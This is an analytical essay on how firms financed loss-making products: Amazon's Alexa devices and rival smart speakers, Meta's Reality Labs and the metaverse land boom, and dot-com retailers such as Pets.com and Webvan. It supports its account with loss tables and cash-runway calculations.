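Estimates of Alexa's 2022 loss differ. *Amazon's money-bleeding Alexa division could face more cuts* (Daniel, 2024) gives a reported $5 billion, while *Amazon devices chief Panos Panay tells FT* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a newsletter item, repeats an estimate of $10 billion. The higher figure is probably a projection for Amazon's whole devices business that later writers attached to Alexa, since Business Insider reported in November 2022 that the whole business was on course to lose about that much. The $5 billion figure is closer to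 the average annual loss over the previous five years.

Amazon replied that it was "focused on the value we create when customers use our services", according to Quartz's *Alexa is losing Amazon billions of dollars*. That was the original plan, but the company has never published figures showing that it worked.

### Google, Apple and Sonos

Google followed much the same plan as Amazon. It released its Home speaker in 2016 and a $49 Mini in 2017, and gave many away in promotions with music services. Its search advertising business paid for the speakers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report what they earned or lost, but Google cut hundreds of jobs in its voice assistant and hardware teams in January 2024.

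Apple priced its speaker from the start to make a profit. The HomePod cost $349 in 2018, about seven times the price of a Mini, and sold slowly. Apple stopped making it in 2021, kept a $99 version, and brought a full-sized model back in 2023 at $299. Any loss on the first HomePod was too small to matter to Apple, which earned most of its money from phones.

Sonos, a Californian company that makes wireless speakers, had no such business behind it. It competed with Amazon but also complemented it by putting Alexa into its Sonos One speaker in 2017. It had to charge $199 for the One when an Echo Dot, the small version of the Echo, cost $50. In January 2020 its chief executive, Patrick Spence, told a US House committee that Google and Amazon were using profits from markets they dominated to sell speakers at prices that companies like his could not match.

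Sonos nevertheless survived and for a time did well, because its customers cared about sound and would pay for it. In 2021, during the pandemic, it made a profit of about $159 million. Demand for home electronics then weakened, and in May 2024 Sonos released a new version of its app that lacked familiar features and often failed to work. Revenue fell from $1.75 billion in the year to September 2022 to about $1.44 billion in the year to September 2025, when it lost about $61 million. Sonos cut about 100 jobs in August 2024 and 200 more the following February, and Spence left. These troubles had little to do with disappointment in voice assistants. A company that makes its money by selling speakers is less exposed if owners only want music, but Sonos also had no parent company to cover its losses.

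### Voice-app developers and component makers

Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in 2015, letting them write "skills", voice-controlled apps for things like quizzes, recipes or bank balances. By 2019 there were more than 100,000. Because a speaker has no screen of icons, owners had to remember a skill's name to open it, and most never got into the habit. The Information reported that Amazon's revenue from skills was $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019, against a target of $5.5 million. Even if that figure was only Amazon's share, thousands of developers had very little to divide.

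Amazon also subsidised some outside developers, with monthly payments for popular skills and free computing on AWS, but ended both schemes in June 2024. Google had gone further a year earlier, when it shut down the system that ran other companies' voice apps on its assistant. As is common for companies that build on another firm's platform, the developers had no contract that obliged Amazon or Google to continue. Those who moved to other products early did better. Voiceflow, a start-up that began with tools for building Alexa skills, switched to software for customer-service chatbots, which businesses would pay for.

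Component makers were in a stronger position. When Amazon sold an Echo for less than it cost to build, its shareholders covered the loss, while the firms that made the chips and microphones still received their full price and got larger orders because retail prices were low. Suppliers risked losing orders when Amazon cut back, but the large ones did not depend on speakers. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company whose processors ran many Echo models, sold far more chips to phone makers.

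Knowles, an American microphone maker, fared worse. It took a large write-down on its consumer microphone business in 2022 and sold it two years later to the chip company Syntiant for $150 million in cash and shares. Its microphones also went into phones, computers and earphones, and sales of phones and computers fell sharply in 2022. Neither company published separate figures for smart speakers, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from the smart speaker slowdown, though the share was probably small at MediaTek.

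### Alexa+ and whether devices now pay

Amazon responded to the Echo's poor earnings with a better assistant, Alexa+, which began to reach customers in March 2025. It uses the same kind of AI as chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it can hold a conversation and carry out tasks with several steps. In the United States it is free for Prime members and costs everyone else $20 a month, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2025) reprinted. In Japan, where it arrived in October 2026, Amazon will charge non-members 3,000 yen a month once an early-access period ends.

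Hardly anyone has reason to pay those prices. When Amazon announced Alexa+, Prime cost $14.99 a month in the United States, less than the assistant alone, and also included free delivery and films. The separate charge for Alexa+ mainly makes Prime look like a bargain. Any benefit will therefore come from people joining Prime or staying in it, and Amazon will again have to estimate how much of that revenue is due to Alexa.

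Amazon would need many paid subscribers to cover its loss. In June 2024, analysts at Bank of America guessed that 100 million people still used Alexa devices and that a tenth of them might pay $5 to $10 a month. Daniel reported that this would bring in $600 million to $1.2 billion a year, but the loss was several times larger. At $20 a month, Amazon would need about 21 million subscribers to take in $5 billion a year, and it would still have to pay for the computing.

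Use has grown. In autumn 2025 Amazon counted "double-digit millions" of people with Alexa+. A year later, *Amazon unveils its newest lineup of Alexa devices* (Amazon, 2026) reported that hundreds of millions were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more than before. More conversation raises Amazon's computing costs, so it helps the company only if it leads customers to spend more.

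Those "experiences" also extend beyond the speaker. In May 2026 Amazon merged Alexa+ with Rufus, the shopping chatbot on its website, to form Alexa for Shopping, according to Quartz. In October 2026 Amazon reported that more than 400 million customers had used the service in the past 12 months, a count that presumably includes people who used Rufus before the merger. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that Americans who used the service spent 50% more per order than those who did not. The old hope of selling through Alexa may be coming true on phones and computers, where shoppers can see what they are buying. But people placing large orders may be more likely to ask for help, and neither figure separates out purchases made through an Echo.

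Google has also begun to charge for part of its assistant. In October 2025 it announced that Gemini, its AI model, would replace the old assistant on its speakers at no cost, but that free-flowing conversation would require a subscription starting at $10 a month. Apple does not charge for Siri. Owners can also talk to ChatGPT on their phones for free, which limits how much any speaker company can charge.

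The last direct statement on whether Amazon's devices make money came that same autumn, when Panos Panay, who took over the business in 2023, told Bloomberg that it was still losing money overall. He said some products were profitable and others were moving toward profit. In May 2026, Shopifreaks described the unit as still under extreme pressure to make a profit. Amazon's accounts include devices within its much larger shopping businesses, so outsiders cannot check whether the unit is profitable.

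Amazon's recent decisions suggest it no longer wants to sell speakers at a loss. The Echo Dot that went on sale in October 2026 costs $99.99, twice the price of the 2016 model. Amazon cut about 250 jobs in its devices unit, mostly in software development, on the day it announced the new Dot, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026).

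Amazon can easily afford to wait for a profit. Its operating profit for the three months to September 2026 was $28.1 billion, roughly what its devices business lost in the five years to 2021. But Amazon (2026) also reported that it spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the previous year, mainly because of spending on AI. The devices business now has to compete for money with data centres that Amazon expects to fill with paying customers.

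## The metaverse: losses paid for by Meta's advertising

Meta, like Amazon, used a very profitable business to pay for devices that lost money. Its losses were larger than Amazon's, and it has published them every quarter since early 2022, so outsiders can track the subsidy and how investors reacted to it.

### What Meta promised and how many people came

When Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta in October 2021, he wrote that he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of digital commerce. People would enter it through virtual reality (VR) headsets, which cover the eyes and show a computer-generated scene. Meta already sold one, the Quest 2, for $299. In December it opened Horizon Worlds, an app in which headset owners appear as cartoon figures, play games together and build places for others to visit.

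Meta also had a defensive reason to spend. Its apps run on phones whose software Apple and Google control. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion of advertising revenue in 2022. If people moved from phones to Meta's headsets, Meta would set such rules itself.

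Few people joined Meta's metaverse. Meta wanted Horizon Worlds to have 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022. In October of that year the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that the company had lowered the target to 280,000 and had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Facebook had about 2.9 billion. Most visitors to Horizon Worlds did not return after the first month, and only 9% of the worlds that users had built ever drew at least 50 people.

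Headsets did better for a while. The research firm IDC counted 11.2 million headsets shipped worldwide in 2021 and 8.8 million in 2022, most of them Meta's. Early in 2023, a Meta executive told staff that the company had sold more than 20 million Quests in total but that newer buyers were using them less than earlier buyers had, according to the technology site The Verge. UploadVR reported that sales at Reality Labs, Meta's headset and glasses division, roughly doubled two years running and reached $2.27 billion in 2021. The division's annual sales have not exceeded that since.

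### What Reality Labs lost

Meta reports results separately for its apps and for Reality Labs. The apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earn almost all their money from advertising. Meta (2022) gave results for Reality Labs for the first time, going back to 2019, and Meta (2026) gives those for 2024 and 2025. The profits and losses below are operating figures.

| Period | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs loss | Profit of Meta's apps | Loss as a share of apps' profit |
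|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $28.5 billion | 16% |
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | $56.9 billion | 18% |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion | $42.7 billion | 32% |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion | $62.9 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion | $87.1 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion | $102.5 billion | 19% |
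| January–March 2026 | $0.4 billion | $4.0 billion | $26.9 billion | 15% |
| April–June 2026 | $0.4 billion | $4.6 billion | $23.4 billion | 20% |
| July–September 2026 | $0.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $17.1 billion | 24% |

The apps' profit fell in the latest quarter largely because of a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement with American states (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Without that charge, the last figure in the table would be 15%.

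Published totals for the division's losses differ mainly because they start at different dates.

| Counting from | Loss up to September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | $100.9 billion |
| January 2020 | $96.4 billion |
| October 2020 | $91.8 billion |
| January 2021 | $89.7 billion |

Meta's Reality Labs division lost $83.6 billion from 2020 to the end of 2025, according to Outlook Respawn's *Meta Retains Optimism in VR After Reality Labs Loses $83.6 Billion* (2026). *Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2* (Whitfield, 2026) gives a total of roughly $88 billion from late 2020 to June 2026. Both totals leave out the division's early years. Facebook bought Oculus, the start-up behind its headsets, for about $2 billion in 2014 and never published what it lost on VR in the next four years.

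Not all of this money was spent on the metaverse. Andrew Bosworth, who ran the division, wrote in December 2022 that about half of its running costs went on augmented reality, meaning glasses that lay images over the wearer's view of the world. The claim that Meta lost $100 billion on the metaverse is therefore too strong, since a large part of that sum paid for research on a product Meta still expects to sell.

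In 2025 Reality Labs spent $21.4 billion, nearly ten times its revenue of $2.2 billion. An independent company with the same accounts and $10 billion in the bank would have run out of money in about six months, or somewhat longer, because part of the loss was share-based pay and depreciation, which don't use up cash straight away. Meta still made an operating profit of $83.3 billion. Reality Labs cost its shareholders about $7.50 a share before tax, in a year when Meta earned $23.49 a share.

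### How far shareholders could limit the spending

Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders cannot remove him or vote down his plans, but they can sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which hurts Meta because it pays its engineers partly in shares. When the price falls, Meta must give them more shares to keep their pay the same, or lose people to other companies.

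Investors first saw the division's results in February 2022, and Meta's shares fell 26% in a day. The loss can hardly have surprised them, since the company had warned in October that it would be about $10 billion. The news was Meta's forecast that revenue would grow by only 3% to 11% in the next quarter, after 20% in the last one. Meta blamed Apple's privacy change, competition for people's time and advertisers' tighter budgets.

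The pressure was greatest that autumn, when Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff by 20% and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta said that its quarterly profit had halved and that Reality Labs would lose more in 2023. The shares fell by about a quarter the next day, and in early November they closed below $90, down from a peak of more than $380 in September 2021.

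Meta's operating profit fell by $17.8 billion between 2021 and 2022. Reality Labs' growing loss accounted for $3.5 billion of that, a fifth, and lower profit from the apps accounted for the rest. But the subsidy looked much larger because it rose from 18% of the apps' profit to 32%. Investors complained most about Reality Labs when the business paying for it was in trouble. Amazon had also turned against its devices business in the year its own profit halved.

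Meta then cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023. Meta (2023) named 2023 its "Year of Efficiency", and by the end of December the company employed 22% fewer people than a year earlier, according to Meta (2024). Total costs rose 1% while revenue rose 16%. Operating profit returned to its 2021 level of $46.8 billion, and the share price almost tripled during the year.

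So Gerstner got the staff cuts he wanted, but not the cap on metaverse spending. Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion in 2023, more than three times his limit. In February 2023, on the day Meta reported the division's record loss for 2022, Zuckerberg told investors that his priorities had not changed, and the shares still jumped (Fortune, 2023). Shareholders had limited Meta's total spending, but most of them put up with Reality Labs once advertising recovered.

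Investors' opinion of the metaverse had not improved, though. *Meta's Zuckerberg plans deep cuts for metaverse efforts* (Wagner, 2025) reported in December 2025 that executives were considering cutting the metaverse group's budget by as much as 30%. Meta's shares rose 3.4% that day, adding about $55 billion to its value. If the group was spending $10 billion a year, a generous guess, a 30% cut would have saved $3 billion. Investors probably expected the spending to keep shrinking, although one day's rise in a share price can have other causes. Meta told Wagner that the savings would go to glasses and other wearable devices, so shareholders would not get the money back.

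The metaverse has since become a smaller worry for Meta's investors than AI. Meta's shares fell nearly 9% on April 30, 2026, partly because the company had raised its forecast of AI spending (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion*, 2026). *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in October Meta was planning a new class of shares without votes, to raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control. Buyers would have even less say than today's shareholders. But Meta would need people to want the shares, so it may become more sensitive to investors' views as it gives them fewer votes.

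### The cuts of 2026 and the move to glasses

In January 2026 Meta cut about 10% of the roughly 15,000 jobs at Reality Labs, or about 1,500, to move money from VR to wearable AI devices. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Jobs at Company's Reality Labs Division* (2026) had reported the plan. Meta closed three of its VR game studios, Sanzaru Games, Twisted Pixel Games and Armature Studio, and reduced a fourth, Camouflaj, which had made a Batman game for the Quest. It had bought all four between 2020 and 2022. Meta also put Horizon Worlds into maintenance mode, according to Whitfield, and Zuckerberg now wants Horizon to succeed on phones.

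Wagner's sources said one reason for cutting the metaverse group harder than others was that the industry-wide competition Meta had expected never came. One argument for losing money on VR had been that another company would own the next platform if Meta did not. Microsoft and Disney had closed their metaverse projects in 2023, and with fewer rivals Meta had less need to hurry.

Meta has found buyers for its glasses, which look like ordinary Ray-Bans and contain a camera, speakers and an AI assistant. Zuckerberg told investors that sales had more than tripled in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs "metaverse" division*. Yet Reality Labs' revenue rose by only 3% that year, probably because headset sales fell by nearly as much as glasses sales rose and because most of the glasses money goes to EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes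 them with Meta.

Outlook Respawn reported that Meta planned to spend about 70% of the division's 2026 operating budget on glasses and other wearables and 30% on VR and Horizon. If total spending stayed near the 2025 level, VR and Horizon would still get about $6.4 billion, three times the whole division's revenue.

The division's loss has hardly shrunk. Meta moved the money it took from VR to another product that isn't yet profitable. Meta (2026) reported a loss of $8.65 billion for the first half of 2026, against $8.74 billion a year earlier, and the division's nine-month loss was $12.8 billion, down 3%. Whitfield pointed out that the loss rose from the first quarter to the second, the first full quarter after the January cuts. The comparison with a year earlier is a better guide, because losses vary with product launches and the second quarter included part of the $1.18 billion that Meta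 spent on severance across the company.

Meta expects to lose $18 billion to $19 billion on the division in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The 2026 forecast implies a loss of $5.2 billion to $6.2 billion in the last quarter. The 2027 forecast is the first time Meta has forecast a large fall in the division's losses. Quest sales dropped again in the third quarter, and Meta has announced no new Quest. Its next VR device is a pair of $1,299.99 glasses due in spring 2027, more than four times the price of the Quest 2 in 2021.

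### Virtual land and its tokens

While Meta was spending its advertising profits, smaller companies were selling plots in other virtual worlds, the best known of which were Decentraland and The Sandbox. Each sold a fixed number of plots, recorded who owned them on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and issued a digital token that people used as money there, called MANA in Decentraland and SAND in The Sandbox. Neither world required a Meta headset, but Facebook's change of name brought a rush of buyers.

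MANA reached $5.85 and SAND $8.40 in late November 2021, four weeks after the announcement. By the end of 2022 both had fallen by about 95%, MANA to about $0.30 and SAND to about $0.38. The crash in all cryptocurrencies explains much of this, since bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value between its November 2021 peak and the end of 2022. Small tokens usually fall further than bitcoin in a bad market, so the end of the metaverse craze accounts for some of the extra fall, but perhaps not all of it.

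Landowners lost money as plots fell in price and as the tokens used to price them lost value. In November 2021 a subsidiary of the Canadian company Tokens.com paid 618,000 MANA, then worth about $2.4 million, for a site in Decentraland's fashion district. Even if the site had kept its full price in MANA, it would have been worth about $185,000 at the end of 2022. Tokens.com later bought Realbotix, a maker of humanoid robots, and took its name in 2024.

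The worlds were also nearly empty. In October 2022 the data firm DappRadar counted 38 active users in Decentraland in a day. Decentraland fairly objected that this counted only people who made a blockchain transaction, and put its visitors at about 8,000 a day. Its token was then worth more than $1 billion in total, or well over $100,000 for each daily visitor. Virtual land also lacks the passing traffic that makes land in a real city valuable, because visitors can jump straight to any address.

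The Sandbox had raised $93 million in November 2021 from investors led by a SoftBank fund. The money helped it last until August 2025, when it cut about half its staff and its majority owner, the Hong Kong company Animoca Brands, took over management from the founders.

Roblox, by contrast, kept growing while its shares crashed. It runs a popular collection of online games, mostly played on phones and computers, and investors treated it as a metaverse company after it listed its shares in 2021. The shares lost more than 80% of their value between November 2021 and May 2022, as rising interest rates hurt most fast-growing companies. Shareholders who had bought at the top lost heavily, but the average number of people using Roblox each day rose from about 46 million in 2021 to 56 million in 2022.

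### Studios, headset makers and Goertek

VR game studios are complementors that need people to own headsets. Many also relied on Meta to pay for games in advance in return for exclusive rights. Quest owners spent about $2 billion in Meta's store between 2019 and September 2023. Meta's usual cut was 30%, which left roughly $1.4 billion for all the developers over more than four years. Reality Labs lost more than that in an average month of 2025.

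As Meta cut back, studios with no business outside VR suffered. The British studio nDreams proposed in 2024 to cut up to 17.5% of its jobs, and Cloudhead Games, the Canadian maker of the shooting game *Pistol Whip*, cut about 70% of its staff in January 2026. Investors' reluctance to fund games of any kind after 2022 also contributed, and studios that had never made a VR game closed too. But *Gorilla Tag*, a free VR game of chase from the American start-up Another Axiom, had taken in more than $100 million by mid-2024. It appealed to the teenagers and children who were by then a large part of the Quest's audience, and it cost little to make.

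Rival headset makers had to compete with Meta's low prices. Zuckerberg said in 2021 that Meta would sell its devices at cost or subsidise them, the same terms on which the Echo was sold. HTC, a Taiwanese company, charged $1,099 for the consumer headset it released in 2023, and in January 2025 it agreed to sell part of its headset engineering team to Google for $250 million. But most of HTC's losses have little to do with VR, because it had been in decline for a decade after losing its place as a leading smartphone maker. Pico, the leading Chinese brand, cut hundreds of jobs in 2023 and carried on because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had bought it two years earlier.

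Magic Leap, an American maker of augmented-reality glasses, had no parent company to cover its losses and ran into trouble before the metaverse craze began. It raised more than $2 billion from investors, sold few headsets and cut about half its staff in April 2020. It survived because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund kept investing and took control, which few companies with only one line of business could expect.

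Parts makers and assembly plants were better protected, as the Echo's chip suppliers were, because Meta paid them even though it lost money on each headset. Goertek, a Chinese manufacturer that assembled both Quest and Pico headsets, looks at first like an exception. In 2022, the year headset shipments began to drop, its profit fell by 59% to about 1.75 billion yuan.

The two events are mostly unrelated. Goertek's revenue rose by about a third that year, and the part of the company that makes headsets, watches and games consoles nearly doubled its sales. The damage came from earphones. In November 2022 an overseas customer, which analysts identified as Apple, told Goertek to stop making one of its audio products. Goertek had bought machinery and parts for that order, and its direct losses and write-downs of stock and equipment came to at least 2 billion yuan in total.

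VR probably hurt Goertek in 2023. Sales in its headset, watch and console business fell by about 7%, and the company's profit dropped again, to about 1.1 billion yuan. Goertek does not say how much of that fall came from headsets. Profit more than doubled in 2024, well before the headset market had recovered. Unlike the studios that made VR games, Goertek could follow Meta's money from headsets to smart glasses, because it assembles both.

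## Dot-com retailers: firms that depended on outside capital

Meta could lose billions of dollars a year on headsets because its advertising business covered the losses. The online retailers of the late 1990s had no other profitable business, so they covered their losses by selling shares, first to venture capitalists and then to the public. When investors stopped buying those shares in 2000, retailers with growing numbers of customers closed within months.

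### Getting big fast

Many dot-com retailers followed a strategy that investors called "get big fast". A firm sold goods for less than it cost to buy and deliver them, advertised heavily, and sold more shares whenever its cash ran low. Profits were supposed to come later, once the firm was too large for rivals to catch.

The idea made some sense, because a large retailer gets better prices from suppliers and spreads the cost of its warehouses over more orders. Some businesses also have network effects, meaning each user gains when others join. On the auction site eBay, for example, sellers go where the buyers are. But strategy+business pointed out that a retailer of new goods doesn't have network effects. Someone buying dog food online gains almost nothing from the shop's other customers.

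Investors backed the strategy anyway. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) offered a model of how sensible investors could do this. Venture capitalists can see what their rivals invest in, but not the research behind it, and results take years. After several rivals have made large bets, venture capitalists whose own research favours a small one may assume that the others know something they don't. Once everyone reasons this way, nobody learns anything from a new investment, because its backer was only copying, and the copying lasts until results come in.

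The press judged internet retailers' 1998 Christmas season by revenue and customer numbers, and online sales beat the widely quoted forecast of $2.3 billion. A year later, the retailers' Christmas revenue had doubled or trebled, but most were still losing money, and investors began to ask when they would make a profit. Share prices peaked in March 2000.

Pets.com sold pet food and supplies, and its television advertisements starred a sock-puppet dog. Its *Form 10-Q* (2000), a quarterly report to American regulators, gives these figures.

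| | October–December 1999 | January–March 2000 | April–June 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $5.2 million | $7.7 million | $8.8 million |
| Cost of the goods, including shipping | $11.6 million | $12.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Marketing and sales costs | $30.7 million | $28.9 million | $17.1 million |
| Net loss | $42.4 million | $39.1 million | $24.1 million |

In the last quarter of 1999, Pets.com spent $2.24 on goods and shipping for every dollar of sales, and by the following spring $1.20. The company kept 25% to 30% of the price of its products after paying its suppliers, but dog food is heavy and it charged customers less for delivery than it paid.

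Advertising was a bigger problem. In the spring of 2000, Pets.com spent $17.1 million on marketing and sales and gained about 179,000 customer accounts, or about $95 for each new account. The average account brought in about $20 of sales that quarter. With a product margin of 25% to 30%, that left $5 or $6 before shipping, so a new customer would have taken more than four years to repay the $95 even if delivery had cost nothing. Marketing and sales also included some warehouse costs, so the true cost of winning a customer was somewhat lower, but Pets.com clearly needed outside money for years.

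### The end of share sales

Pets.com raised $75.3 million when it went public in February 2000, a month before the market peaked. It was the only online pet retailer to go public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pets.com Rolls Over, Prepares to Shut Down*. It had also paid Disney in shares for about $11 million of television advertising.

That source of funds dried up over the next few months. Goldfarb and colleagues counted 44 stock market listings by internet companies in the third quarter of 1999 and none in the fourth quarter of 2000. Investors promised $15.1 billion to internet-related venture funds in the last quarter of 1999 and $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

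Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that investors stopped funding internet firms altogether, rather than switching to cheaper and more cautious ones, partly because of how venture capitalists are paid. Venture capitalists take a share of the profits but do not repay losses, so they have a reason to gamble. An outside investor who sees several expensive failures cannot easily tell whether the next start-up is another gamble or a more modest plan. The safe choice is to fund neither, so firms with sound plans lose their funding too.

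A low share price also meant that a company had to sell more shares to raise the same sum. Pets.com needed another $20 million to $30 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Pets.com to be put to sleep*. At its February price of $11 a share, it could have raised $25 million by selling 2.3 million new shares. At $1 a share, it would have had to sell 25 million, when only about 35 million already existed. The shares fell to 22 cents when the company announced its closure.

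Investors had good reason to refuse. Pets.com did not expect to make a profit until 2002, and it had lost $8 million a month that spring. Even at half that rate, $30 million would have lasted less than eight months. CNNMoney (2000) reported that the company's bankers approached about 50 possible partners or buyers, and fewer than eight were willing to visit. Pets.com announced on November 7, 2000 that it was closing, and laid off about 255 of its 320 staff. Deseret News' *Unable to find capital or buyer, Pets.com announces shutdown* (2000) listed it among the internet companies that had closed for lack of cash.

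Customers kept shopping online. The US Census Bureau puts American online retail sales at about $28 billion in 2000, $34 billion in 2001, $45 billion in 2002 and $57 billion in 2003. Amazon reported 14 million customer accounts in 1999, 20 million in 2000 and 25 million in 2001.

Customers did not leave most of the failed firms either. Pets.com's customer accounts grew by 68% in the second quarter of 2000, but its sales rose only 14% from the previous quarter, so the new customers cannot have bought much. Webvan had 640,000 active customers in early 2001, according to E-Commerce Times' *Webvan Pledges Cost-Cutting Measures*, and about 750,000 when it closed that July, according to GlobeSt's *Webvan Group Drives Off Into Sunset* (2001). InternetNews' *Webvan Runs Out Of Gas* (2001) attributes part of Webvan's trouble to the loss of customers who had worked at other dot-coms. Those losses may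 have hurt it in San Francisco, but its total number of customers still rose.

eToys sold more toys at Christmas 2000 than the year before, but only about half as many as it had forecast. It had built warehouses to handle the forecast sales, and it went bankrupt the following March.

### How long the cash lasted

An investor could use a firm's published accounts to estimate how long its cash would last. *Explaining the E-Commerce Shakeout* (Rovenpor, 2004) describes a common method, which divides the firm's cash by the amount that its operations alone use each quarter. The financial news site TheStreet.com had $65 million in mid-2000 and was using $23.5 million a quarter, so it had enough cash for 2.8 quarters.

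Pets.com had $37.2 million in cash on June 30, 2000. The answer depends on what counts as spending.

| What counts as spending | Cash used per month | Runway from June 30, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations only, January–June | $9.1 million | 4.1 months |
| Operations, equipment and investments, January–June | $11.3 million | 3.3 months |
| Net loss, April–June | $8.0 million | 4.6 months |

Pets.com expected its money to last into the first quarter of 2001, which would have meant cutting its spending to about $6 million a month. It announced its closure a little over four months after the end of June, so the simple formula was closer than the company's forecast. The match is partly luck, because Pets.com closed before its cash ran out, as a firm must if it wants to pay its staff and suppliers.

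The formula gives a similar result for Webvan. The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001) reported that it agreed to merge with its rival HomeGrocer in June 2000, partly because Wall Street would not fund two online grocers. The merged company was to have $650 million in cash. By the end of March 2001 it had about $115 million, and it had lost $86.1 million that quarter before special charges, according to InternetNews' *Internet Grocer Seeks an Angel* (2001). At that rate its cash would have lasted four months, to the end of July, and it closed on July 9.

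Webvan spent $143 for every $100 of food it sold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Web Grocer, the Time Is Overripe*. It lost about $48 on an average order of $112. More orders could have reduced the loss, because its warehouses were more than half empty, but Webvan ran out of money before it could fill them.

In March 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, the financial weekly Barron's ranked 207 internet companies by how long their cash would last. Its reporter Jack Willoughby estimated that 51 would run out within a year. The article became famous as a warning, but it was better at predicting which companies would need new money than which would close. Of seven that Willoughby named as likely to run out soon, only the health site drkoop.com shut down, and not until December 2001. The music retailer CDnow, the grocer Peapod, the medical site Medscape and the research service Infonautics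 found buyers or merged. The software sellers Secure Computing and Intraware carried on for years.

Nobody seems to have published a check of all 51 companies. These seven suggest that a firm running short of cash has to find money within months, and that its owners then take whatever terms they can get. Bertelsmann, the German media group, bought CDnow for $117 million, a small fraction of CDnow's earlier market value. CDnow's customers hardly noticed, but anyone who had bought its shares near their peak lost most of their money.

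Rovenpor also looked at 31 failed dot-coms that had gone public or were about to. On average, they had enough cash for just over a year. Pets.com and Webvan were therefore closer to running out of cash than the average failed firm when they reported their last accounts.

Because these companies had raised money by selling shares, shareholders took most of the losses. Pets.com had raised about $184 million in cash from investors but owed its suppliers only $5 million at the end of June 2000. Amazon was its largest shareholder, and an Amazon spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the value of the stake was "down to zero". Staff lost their jobs and the options that made up part of their pay. Some of Webvan's drivers and warehouse workers had briefly held options worth a lot of money, and one of its first couriers told the newspaper that he never cashed any in.

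### Amazon's bond and eBay's profits

Amazon lost far more money than Pets.com. Its net loss for the first half of 2000 was $625.6 million, according to Publishers Weekly (2000), though much of this came from accounting charges that used no cash. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of money within a year. Amazon's finance chief, Warren Jenson, replied that the company had $908 million in the bank, the same figure as in its published results (Amazon, 2000).

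Much of that money came from Amazon's sale of €690 million (roughly $680 million) of convertible bonds in February 2000, about a month before the market peaked. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Lenders accept less interest because they may profit if the shares rise. Amazon's shares fell, so the lenders kept their bonds, which Amazon did not have to repay until 2010. In *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders*, Bezos (2001) credited this sale for the $1.1 billion in cash and securities that Amazon held at the end of 2000.

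Year-end figures can make the finances of a retailer like Amazon look stronger than they are. Customers pay at once, while Amazon pays its suppliers weeks later, so its cash peaks just after Christmas and falls when the suppliers' bills come due. By the end of March 2001 Amazon had about $643 million left, less than it had raised from the bond. Without the bond sale or other new money, it would have run out of cash by that spring. It might have cut its spending sooner, but suppliers who doubted its finances could have asked for payment in advance, which would have worsened the shortage.

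Amazon had also begun to need less money. Its operating loss, excluding some charges, fell from 26% of sales in the last quarter of 1999 to 6% a year later. Its main American business, which sold books, music and video, was already making an operating profit. The bond therefore gave Amazon more time while its losses were shrinking, and the company made its first full-year profit in 2003. Webvan's $650 million did not help in the same way, because its warehouses kept losing money.

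eBay did not need investors' money to keep going. It charged sellers a fee and left them to store and post the goods, so it had no stock to buy and no warehouses to fill. It made a profit of about $48 million in 2000 and $90 million in 2001. Its shares fell sharply in the crash, but the fall could not close the company.

Some retailers did well by starting later or growing slowly. Newegg, which sells computer equipment, opened in 2001 and sold $1.3 billion of goods in 2005. FreshDirect offered much the same service as Webvan, but only around New York and from a single warehouse. It was profitable by 2006, according to strategy+business.

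### How many dot-coms survived

A smaller share of internet firms failed in the crash than the famous failures suggest. Rovenpor cites the research firm Webmergers.com, which counted 225 internet company failures in 2000 and 537 in 2001. Together these made up between 7% and 10% of the internet firms then in existence, though some others failed later.

Goldfarb and colleagues studied firms that were not chosen for their fame. They began with 1,142 funding requests that one venture capital fund received between 1998 and 2002 and mostly turned down. They excluded businesses that did not rely on the internet and those that never had a working website with something to sell, leaving 788 firms. In 2004 they searched for each one in archived websites and news databases, and counted it as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service described in the request.

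By that test, 48% had survived. The university's summary of the paper, *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006), calls this a five-year survival rate. The paper's own estimate for a firm's first five years is slightly higher, at 53%. On average, about 14% of the firms closed each year after 1999, close to the rate among American carmakers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s.

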